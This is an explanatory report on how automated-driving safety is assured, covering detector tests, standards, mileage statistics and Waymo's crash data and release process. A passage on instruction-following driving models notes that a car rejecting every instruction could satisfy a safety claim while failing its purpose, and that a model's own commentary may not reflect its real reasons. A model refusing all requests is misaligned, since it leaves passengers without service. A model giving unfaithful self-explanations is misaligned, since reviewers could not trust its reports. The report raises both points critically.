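Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain (ODD) deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, standing still or moving at a constant speed in one direction. The data had to include pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing to running, with some only partly visible and a balance of sexes and ages.

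The developers generated 4,928 scenarios with eight simulated people, and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, for which the car should not brake. They trained the detector on three of the people, all adults, and tested it internally on two more. Engineers who had not developed the model verified it on the last three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

| Result on the verification images | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
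|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The cage rejected every pyramid but also rejected some real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but on the last row it met only the 3% limit used in their results, not the 1% limit in their written requirement.

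Most of SMIRK's limits were adapted from earlier research, including an example in the AMLAS guidance. Unlike the shuttle's, they therefore don't come from an acceptable rate of collisions, and meeting them does not show how many people SMIRK would hit.

Tests of the whole system used 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed and appearance to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. SMIRK detected the person correctly, but the distance was too short to avoid a collision, and the car hit them with almost no loss of speed. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

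Borg and colleagues did not show that the argument would hold on a real road, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Little varied in their simulated scenes except the clouds, so the detector was never tested on the bins, dogs and signposts found along ordinary roads. All the simple shapes also had the same basic radar signature. SMIRK's requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road, such as the woman in front of the Cruise car. The study dates from 2022, and a newer detector might make fewer mistakes, but its developer would still need to provide the evidence missing from this study.

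### Why a good average is not enough

SMIRK's safety cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. He was the only man in the verification data, so the paper's results for men come only from images of him. If the three people in that data appeared equally often at close range, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the close-range images of him, above the 7% limit that it met on average. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and did not discuss the worker.

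The detector's own misses also clustered. It missed the person in 165 (16%) of the 1,031 images where someone touched the edge of the picture. It also missed the person in 165 images where someone was within 50 metres, so nearly all its close misses probably involved someone entering or leaving the camera's view, as a person stepping into the road from the side would.

Lighting can have the same effect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that fails more often in bright sunlight. Its developer could correct this by collecting more sunny images, but can't find such a pattern if nobody recorded the lighting.

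Errors also repeat from one video frame to the next. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car can make up for a detector's mistakes by taking the majority result from several frames. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the shuttle overlooks someone only if the detector misses them in at least three frames out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

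That is about 10 people in a million, close to the shuttle's limit of 7. Now suppose the detector finds 99 people out of 100 in every frame but misses the hundredth, who is wearing a dark coat against a dark hedge, in all five. Its miss rate per frame is still 1%, but taking a majority no longer helps, and the shuttle overlooks 10,000 people in a million.

SMIRK's results were closer to the second case. The detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual figure was about 70 times as high. Once the safety cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a pedestrian it wrongly rejects is missed in every later image. Developers should therefore count missed pedestrians as well as missed images.

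### Proving properties or adding checks

A developer can try to prove that the network behaves correctly. This has worked for some networks with simple inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a collision avoidance system for drones, in which engineers proved that the system's neural network gave consistent steering advice within defined regions.

Proof is harder for camera images, because each SMIRK image has about 361,000 pixels and there is no exact definition of a pedestrian to prove the network against. Engineers can instead prove that slight changes to the pixels of one image won't change the network's answer, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers learn little from this about how the network will perform in rain. Proof is more useful for the shuttle's written rules on speed and braking.

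The other strategy is to surround the network with checks that restrict what it can make the vehicle do. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares a learned component's behaviour with formally written rules while the system runs, and argues that this monitor can serve as an independent safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor is easier to examine than the network, and it logs violations, which engineers can use to improve the model.

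For the shuttle, the check could be a lidar sensor and a short program that stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path, without having to identify whether the object is a person. ATG switched off a similar safeguard when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking. But a simple check can also stop the shuttle for a drifting plastic bag, and if that happens often, the developer will be tempted to make the check less sensitive.

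SMIRK's cage can only prevent braking, so it offers no protection when the detector misses someone, even though the radar has already found an object there. It also treats unfamiliar images as suspect, even when the detector can recognise the person in them. The construction worker was unfamiliar, but the detector alone missed him in fewer than 0.1% of his images.

A good check can greatly reduce what the developer has to show about the network. If the lidar check caught 99 of every 100 people the detector missed, the limit on the detector's misses could rise from 7 in a million to 700 in a million. About 4,300 independent approaches without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence, compared with more than 400,000 for the original one. But someone crouching low might escape both, so the developer would have to measure the 99% on people the detector had missed, and a good detector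 misses very few.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 turns this kind of work into guidance for the car industry. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), its process starts with the safety argument and the requirements for the AI system, then moves to data and model development. Developers have to return to the requirements later, because these also draw on weaknesses that appear once the system is in use.

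ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how to divide a system between the two, using the example of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The developer first decides which parts ISO 26262 still covers, then applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its model. In the shuttle, the brake circuits would remain under ISO 26262, while the pedestrian detector would come under ISO/PAS 8800.

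*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the new guidance shifts attention from the code to the data and tools. It also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. AMLAS similarly takes the system's safety requirements as given. The shuttle's developer made that conversion when it divided the permitted failures among detection, decisions and braking, but it could not have used either method to check whether the shares were right.

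### One network from camera to steering

That division is possible only if the shuttle detects people and decides what to do in separate steps. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands, so the developer could not test detection and decisions separately and would have to merge their limits of 7 and 1 failures in a million into a single limit of 8. The developer's proof about the speed rules would also no longer apply, because the network would have replaced the rules.

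Recordings are also less useful for testing an end-to-end network, because the video doesn't change when the network steers differently from the original driver. To test the consequences, the developer needs a simulator, a closed course or driving on the road. The developer could also train the network to list the people it detects, but would then have to show that its steering depends on that list.

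*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's camera-based system as end-to-end. Tesla runs new versions in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, where the software makes predictions but doesn't control the car. More than 200 triggers flag possible errors, and Tesla uses the resulting data to retrain the network. With so many cars, this is a good way to find rare situations, although each trigger finds only the kind of discrepancy its designers anticipated. Ullrich and colleagues add that moving from shadow mode to real driving needs a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no further information about its own.

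### Systems that take instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models also accept instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to overtake or reverse, and the model has to either follow or reject the instruction. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for writing safety cases for such systems. Its example is SimLingo, which drives in a simulator using a camera.

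The hazard analysis for SimLingo covers nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. For each one, it describes what would happen if SimLingo followed a dangerous instruction. It also includes "safe events", which describe the result of following a suitable instruction. The safety case then needs claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. A car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first claim but never reach its destination, and rejecting a sensible request to stop could itself be dangerous.

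The shuttle's safety argument was organised by component, from perception to decision-making to braking. SimLingo's includes a claim about processing camera images, but divides its argument about instructions by manoeuvre. This suits a model with few internal steps to inspect, because a tester can observe whether the car refuses to reverse. It is harder to show that the list of manoeuvres is complete, because the safety of a manoeuvre depends on the surroundings. An instruction to reverse is safe when the car is leaving an empty parking bay but not when a child is behind it.

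If the model doesn't detect the child, it may accept the instruction and drive into the child. Its ability to refuse is therefore not a backup for detection, but a separate rear sensor that blocked the movement would be. SimLingo also comments on its own driving, but the same model generates the comments, so a reviewer would need evidence that they match the real reasons for its actions. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions, and they leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

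*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in cars and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want. A carmaker that buys a model from another company can add its own safeguards, but may not be able to inspect the training data that AMLAS's data stage depends on. The paper also considers delayed steering, since even a correct answer can come too late. At 15 mph, the shuttle travels another 3.4 metres in an extra half-second, more than the gap between its path and the parked van.

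## How safe is safe enough, and how much driving would show it?

The shuttle's limit of 7 late detections in a million encounters came from collision rates that Krook and colleagues considered acceptable. A developer who preferred a limit ten times looser could follow the same method and reach the opposite conclusion about the same shuttle. Someone therefore has to choose a standard of acceptable risk and gather enough evidence to show that the vehicle meets it. A large fleet can do this within months for injuries, but needs years for deaths.

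### Four standards

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, distinguish an absolute notion of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, in which a low enough risk is tolerable. They think the public leans towards the absolute notion and engineers towards the relative one. Only the relative notion is workable for cars, because a car that avoided every risk could never drive. There are at least four versions of the relative notion.

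| Standard | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable | Too vague to test without acceptance criteria |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Any further precaution would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent | Depends on the price put on harm, and sets no fixed level of risk |
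| Fewer harms than human drivers | Fewer deaths and injuries per mile than people cause in the same places | A good total can hide a group that is worse off |
| Competent and careful driver | The car does at least as well as a good driver would | Nobody has agreed on a full numerical description of a good driver |

British courts have applied the "reasonably practicable" test since 1949. It requires a developer to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly larger than the benefit. Suppose an extra sensor would cost $1,000 per shuttle and prevent one death for every 10,000 shuttles, or $10 million per death prevented. If the regulator also values a prevented death at $10 million, the developer has to fit the sensor. At $20,000 per shuttle, it could probably leave the sensor out. A developer can therefore fail the test by omitting a cheap improvement, even if its shuttle is far safer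 than any human driver.

The comparison with human drivers depends on which humans and which cars. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes two versions. Under a "positive risk balance", the automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must perform at least as well overall as the one it replaces. The first is stricter, because many cars now on the road are old and lack modern safety features.

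The careful-driver standard overlaps with another standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues explain that European approval rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The related United Nations rules accept that even a competent driver can't prevent some collisions.

### Passing one standard and failing another

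Imagine a city that replaces all its human drivers with driverless cars. The figures are made up.

| People killed per year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 70 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The driverless cars cause 40% fewer deaths than human drivers but kill twice as many cyclists. They fail the careful-driver standard if a careful driver would have given the cyclists more room. They fail the "reasonably practicable" test if the developer could have cheaply corrected the fault, for instance by training the network on more cyclists. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on the developer's acceptance criteria. The cars would pass if the only criterion were total deaths, but fail if each group of road users had its own.

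In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car's first impact with the woman may pass the careful-driver standard, since a human would probably have hit her too. It could still fail the "reasonably practicable" test if Cruise could easily have programmed the car to slow down when it predicted a collision in the next lane. Driving on with her underneath fails the careful-driver standard, however many millions of miles Cruise's cars had driven without incident.

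Waymo uses several standards at once. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) call the choice between overall crash rates and good behaviour in single events a false one. They list twelve criteria for approving a new version of a driving system, including its predicted collision rate compared with that of human drivers, its reactions compared with those of a model driver, and its behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The last of these should reveal the cyclist problem in the imaginary city if the target is strict enough. The paper gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict Waymo's are.

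### The argument for starting early

Kalra and Groves (2017), of the American research institute RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tried hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of them, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. Waymo cites this study on its website to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection.

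In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American figure, suppose driverless cars cover a tenth of the miles. Deploying cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting ten years for better ones, would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in total. Cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 a year, so if an early crash turned the public against driverless cars and delayed the much safer ones by just over a year, the delay would cancel the whole gain from early use. But if the early cars improved steadily from 10% to 90% safer over the ten years, they would save about 20,000 lives, and the delay would have to last more than five years to cancel that. The case for early deployment therefore depends on whether the cars improve quickly in service and whether the developer can keep the public's trust.

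Some objections concern consent and who bears the risk, rather than total harm. A cyclist riding beside a driverless car has not chosen to take part, unlike the car's passengers. Defenders reply that the cyclist never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted humans either. This is true, but a company running driverless cars is deciding how much risk to impose on a city in order to develop its product, which individual human drivers don't do. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people, as they do in the imaginary city. Nolte and colleagues discuss work by Koopman and Widen, who argue that definitions of safety based on net physical or monetary harm are too narrow for this reason among others.

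A practical objection seems stronger. Kalra and Groves assume that the first cars are 10% safer, but a developer can't know before deploying its cars whether they will reduce deaths by that much. Another RAND paper explains why.

### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. If deaths happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Suppose the developer wants to be confident at level C, such as 95%, that its true rate is below r. It has to drive far enough that a fleet with a rate of r would have had no more than a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

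e^(−rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by that rate, which comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover it.

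One death lengthens the test, though it does not prove that the cars are worse than humans. If r is the human death rate per mile and n is the number of miles driven, the chance of at most one death at that rate is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. If a developer stops the test after 275 million miles without a death and a death follows at 276 million, the original conclusion no longer holds.

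The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious outcomes. The first two human rates below are Waymo's benchmarks for its five main operating areas, and count vehicles in crashes. The last is Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which counts people killed.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
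| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because Waymo does not report them separately and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, regardless of fault, but they exclude crashes for which Waymo had not obtained a police report. If each crash had killed one person, the required distance would be about 711 million miles.

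The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a particular city. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a republished Waymo blog post, reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average is about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. To show that it was safer than local drivers, a fleet would therefore need to drive roughly 800 million miles without a death in Boston, but only about 90 million in Memphis.

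A small improvement is much harder to demonstrate than a large one. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a developer needs data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have a good chance of showing that cars with 10% fewer deaths really are safer, it would need more than 50 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need about 250 years. A regulator who wanted to follow the policy that Kalra and Groves favour would therefore have to rely on less serious crashes, simulation and other parts of the safety case instead of road deaths.

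### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit for software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. A system with failure rate λ gets through n miles without a failure with probability e^(−λn). Adding this up over all values of λ gives 1/n, and doing the same for n + m miles gives 1/(n + m). Given n miles without a failure, the chance of another m miles without one is therefore:

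n / (n + m)

When m equals n, the chance is one half, so a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. Its chance of driving a further nine times that distance without a death is one in ten. Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with systems such as aircraft controls, for which designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They concluded that testing could not show that a system met this target, and that the other evidence then available, such as good development practice, was far from enough to make up the difference.

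An assessor rarely starts out knowing nothing. The developer has a safety case with hazard analyses, proofs and test results, and the assessor must decide how much weight to give it. Choosing a complete starting belief is risky, because two that look equally sensible can lead to very different answers. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce that risk. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable starting belief that fits. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

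Suppose the safety case convinces the assessor, with confidence θ, that the death rate is no higher than ε, which is well below the human rate r. The least favourable belief that fits puts the good cases exactly at ε and all the others only just above r, where a clean record is least likely to expose them. After n miles without a death, confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is:

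θ × e^(−εn) / [θ × e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) × e^(−rn)]

If ε is a tenth of the human rate, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before driving that the cars are ten times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they match human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

A convincing safety case can therefore replace about 200 million miles of driving, while a weak one leaves the developer needing more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The assessor can't use the method to check whether 90% is justified, and an assessor who accepts a safety case too easily will also accept too few miles.

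### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the only driverless fleet with enough published mileage for a serious comparison with human drivers. Its newest peer-reviewed results come from two studies that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted by July 2026. One compares 127 million driverless miles with human driving at the same places, days of the week and times of day. It found 359 fewer crashes with injuries, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo conducted both studies using its own mileage data, and its summary, which Awan republished, does not include confidence intervals.

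Time of day matters when comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, because Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight. On weekends, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2.5 to 6 times the average. A comparison that ignored time of day would therefore measure Waymo's night driving against mostly daytime human driving and underestimate Waymo's advantage.

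Waymo also keeps a running comparison on its website, which covers more miles than any of its papers. It uses much the same method as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper on 56.7 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges are standard 95% intervals for rare events and allow only for chance in Waymo's own count.

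| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo has had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists than human drivers would have had: 7 instead of 93 for pedestrians, and 9 instead of 65 for cyclists. Its good total has therefore not come at the expense of people outside the car, and the imaginary city's problem does not apply to its record so far.

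The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks do not use this correction, so an error in it could not explain those results.

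These figures settle the question for injuries and airbag deployments, and very probably for serious injuries, on surface streets in the places where Waymo has driven most. The question remains open for deaths and for freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven too little there. Some crash types are also still too rare to judge. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

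### Independent checks and objections

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, about 22% qualified, including 64 with driverless Waymos. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026).

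The 68% reduction IIHS found is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but IIHS also counts crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, it found a reduction of 81%. The IIHS study had only 64 crashes to count, so the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Even a 60% reduction would be a large improvement.

The results for individual cities are much less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. Waymo's figure also depends heavily on its human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but the human rates it compares them with are very different (6.71 and 1.95). An error in the human rate for San Francisco would therefore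 change the city's result far more than a few extra Waymo crashes would. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers, but the sample was small.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better because they have no occupants to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those involving an occupied driverless car, 14% of those involving an empty one, and 66% of those between human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

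If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often per crash as its occupied ones, then by Jang's proportions it would have had roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would still be about 72%. Waymo points out that airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did, and its own cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the result, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Jang's paper is a single-author preprint that relies on a language model to classify the crashes, so its percentages need confirmation.

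Empty miles also matter to someone deciding whether to give up driving. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so a ride that replaces a private drive takes almost two Waymo miles for every mile the passenger would have driven. An 82% reduction per mile therefore becomes about 64% per passenger mile. Human taxis drive empty too, so the reduction is larger for someone who would otherwise have taken a taxi.

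The benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. To account for old cars, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so old cars explain little of the difference. Waymo can't be compared directly with careful drivers, because nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive. But its serious-injury result would still be better than a much tougher benchmark, since even the top of its range, about 9 crashes, is less than a sixth of the 58 expected of average drivers.

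Other drivers are largely responsible for some of the remaining crashes. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and its reduction there is only 48%. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Driverless cars may share the blame for some of these crashes if they brake more abruptly than other drivers expect, but Jang found no sign that they were stationary at impact unusually often.

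Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Their record is therefore good evidence about the service that produced it, but weak evidence about snow, unmapped roads or another company's cars. IIHS makes a related complaint that the federal reporting system requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

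### Scenario tests and simulation

A developer has no driverless crash record before its first launch, so it has to rely on other evidence. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method that starts with a database of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, recorded from ordinary traffic and past accidents. For each scenario, the developer estimates how often it occurs, how likely the automated car is to crash in it, and how badly people would be hurt. The developer then multiplies the three and adds up the results over the whole operational design domain to estimate the total risk.

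Simulation makes this practical because it skips the uneventful miles. The shuttle meets someone stepping out suddenly about once in 100 hours. Ten shuttles running twelve hours a day would need more than 200 years to meet 100,000 such encounters on the road. A computer can simulate them in days and vary the pedestrian's speed, the light and the state of the road each time. The result still depends on the figure of once in 100 hours, which has to be measured on real streets.

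Scenario tests are also the natural way to apply the careful-driver standard, since the developer can put a model of a good driver in the same situation as the car, as Waymo's collision-avoidance test does. Building such a model for every kind of situation is slow. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a project in which expert assessors rated people's driving so that researchers could express good driving as mathematical rules. So far the project has shown that this approach works for keeping a distance on motorways.

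Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, because its road record can't yet show whether its system reduces deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights avoids many of these crashes. The second is more informative because it tests the system's reactions, though both results come from Waymo's own simulator.

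Ordinary test drives can also supply scenarios. When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Waymo (2020) describes simulating what its system would have done from that moment. The result also depends on how the simulated people nearby respond, since they can't just repeat what the real people did.

### How a developer validates a simulator

Simulated results are useful only if the simulator resembles the road closely enough for the claim in question. Op den Camp and de Gelder want the safety case to document the validation of the scenario database, the sampling methods, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people. They do not specify a validation method, but the general approach is to repeat real events in the simulator and compare the results.

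The shuttle's developer could begin with the brakes. It would run the same 50 stops on a track and in the simulator, on dry and wet asphalt, and compare the stopping distances. For the sensors, it would recreate scenes from its recordings and check whether the detection network misses the same people in the simulated images as in the real ones, because unnaturally clean images could make the network look better than it is. It would also compare the simulated pedestrians' speeds and hesitations with footage from the fixed cameras at the crossings.

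Engineers should not use the same tests to adjust the simulator and to validate it, for the same reason that they should not test a network on its training data. They also need to set the permitted error in advance. An error of 20 centimetres in stopping distance may be harmless when the shuttle stops 2 metres short of a person, but not when it stops 10 centimetres short.

A simulator can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the combination, so the developer should finish by testing a prediction. It could use the simulator to forecast how often the shuttle will brake hard for a pedestrian over the next three months, then count how often it does. Hard braking is common enough to check in that time. Collisions should be too rare, so the developer then has to argue that a simulator which predicts hard braking correctly also predicts collisions correctly. That argument is weakest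 for the rarest and most violent events, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

### Old miles and new software

All the mileage calculations assume that r stays constant, but a software update can lower or raise it. After an update, earlier miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

Waymo pools all its driverless miles, whichever version drove them. It defends this as common practice, noting that studies of automatic emergency braking often group several manufacturers' systems together. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but much less useful for deciding whether to release the next version. Waymo relies on its safety case for that decision.

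Waymo's fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month in mid-2026. Suppose one software version drives for a month and nothing else changes. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and a version as safe as Waymo's average would have about 11, so the difference would be clear. Human drivers would have between three and four crashes with a serious injury or death, so even a month with none would barely count as evidence of an improvement. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

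Testing each new version in situations that earlier ones handled well restores some of the value, as evidence, of the miles driven by earlier versions. The criteria of Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues include a check on whether predicted collisions have increased since earlier releases. But such tests can detect deterioration only in the situations they include. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests missed, a developer releasing monthly updates would have an 11% chance of introducing at least one such fault in a year, however many miles earlier versions had driven safely.

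## Who decides that a system is ready, and what does the law require?

A developer that releases new driving software every month must decide each time whether the new version may carry the public, where, and on what conditions. Engineers call this decision a readiness determination, and at Waymo senior staff make it. US federal law does not require anyone outside the company to approve the software first, but in the European Union a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle.

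### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* is the fullest public account of how a company decides that a system is ready. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies these criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

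| Group | Criteria | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether staff have analysed the hazards and possible attacks, and tested every requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity situations; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; traffic rules; impeded progress | How the release drives in simulation, on closed courses and on the road |
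| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | How much harm each software bug could do, and whether any serious risk is still open |
| Service | Field safety | Whether the company can spot new dangers and suspend the service |

The "impeded progress" criterion covers cars that stop or slow down where they shouldn't. Reviewers count delays to other vehicles, stops near fast roads and cars that staff have to retrieve. A collision rate would leave out most of these events, such as Waymo's cars blocking junctions during San Francisco's power cut.

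Waymo checks how the release performs in a list of scenarios that could badly injure someone. It also tracks how often staff discover scenarios that were not on the list. If they are still finding many, the list is a poor guide to what the cars will meet.

Four of the criteria (system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety) are mainly tests of whether staff have done their work thoroughly. Under risk management, for example, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline.

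### From test results to approval

If Waymo wants to release software that can drive in denser fog, the specialist who owns each release criterion and runs its tests first proposes targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns the proposals into guidance, which Waymo's Safety Board approves or changes before the evaluation starts. Setting the targets in advance makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

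After the tests, each owner writes a report on the release and presents it. The steering committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. Other staff separately review whether the company is ready to run the expanded service and handle incidents.

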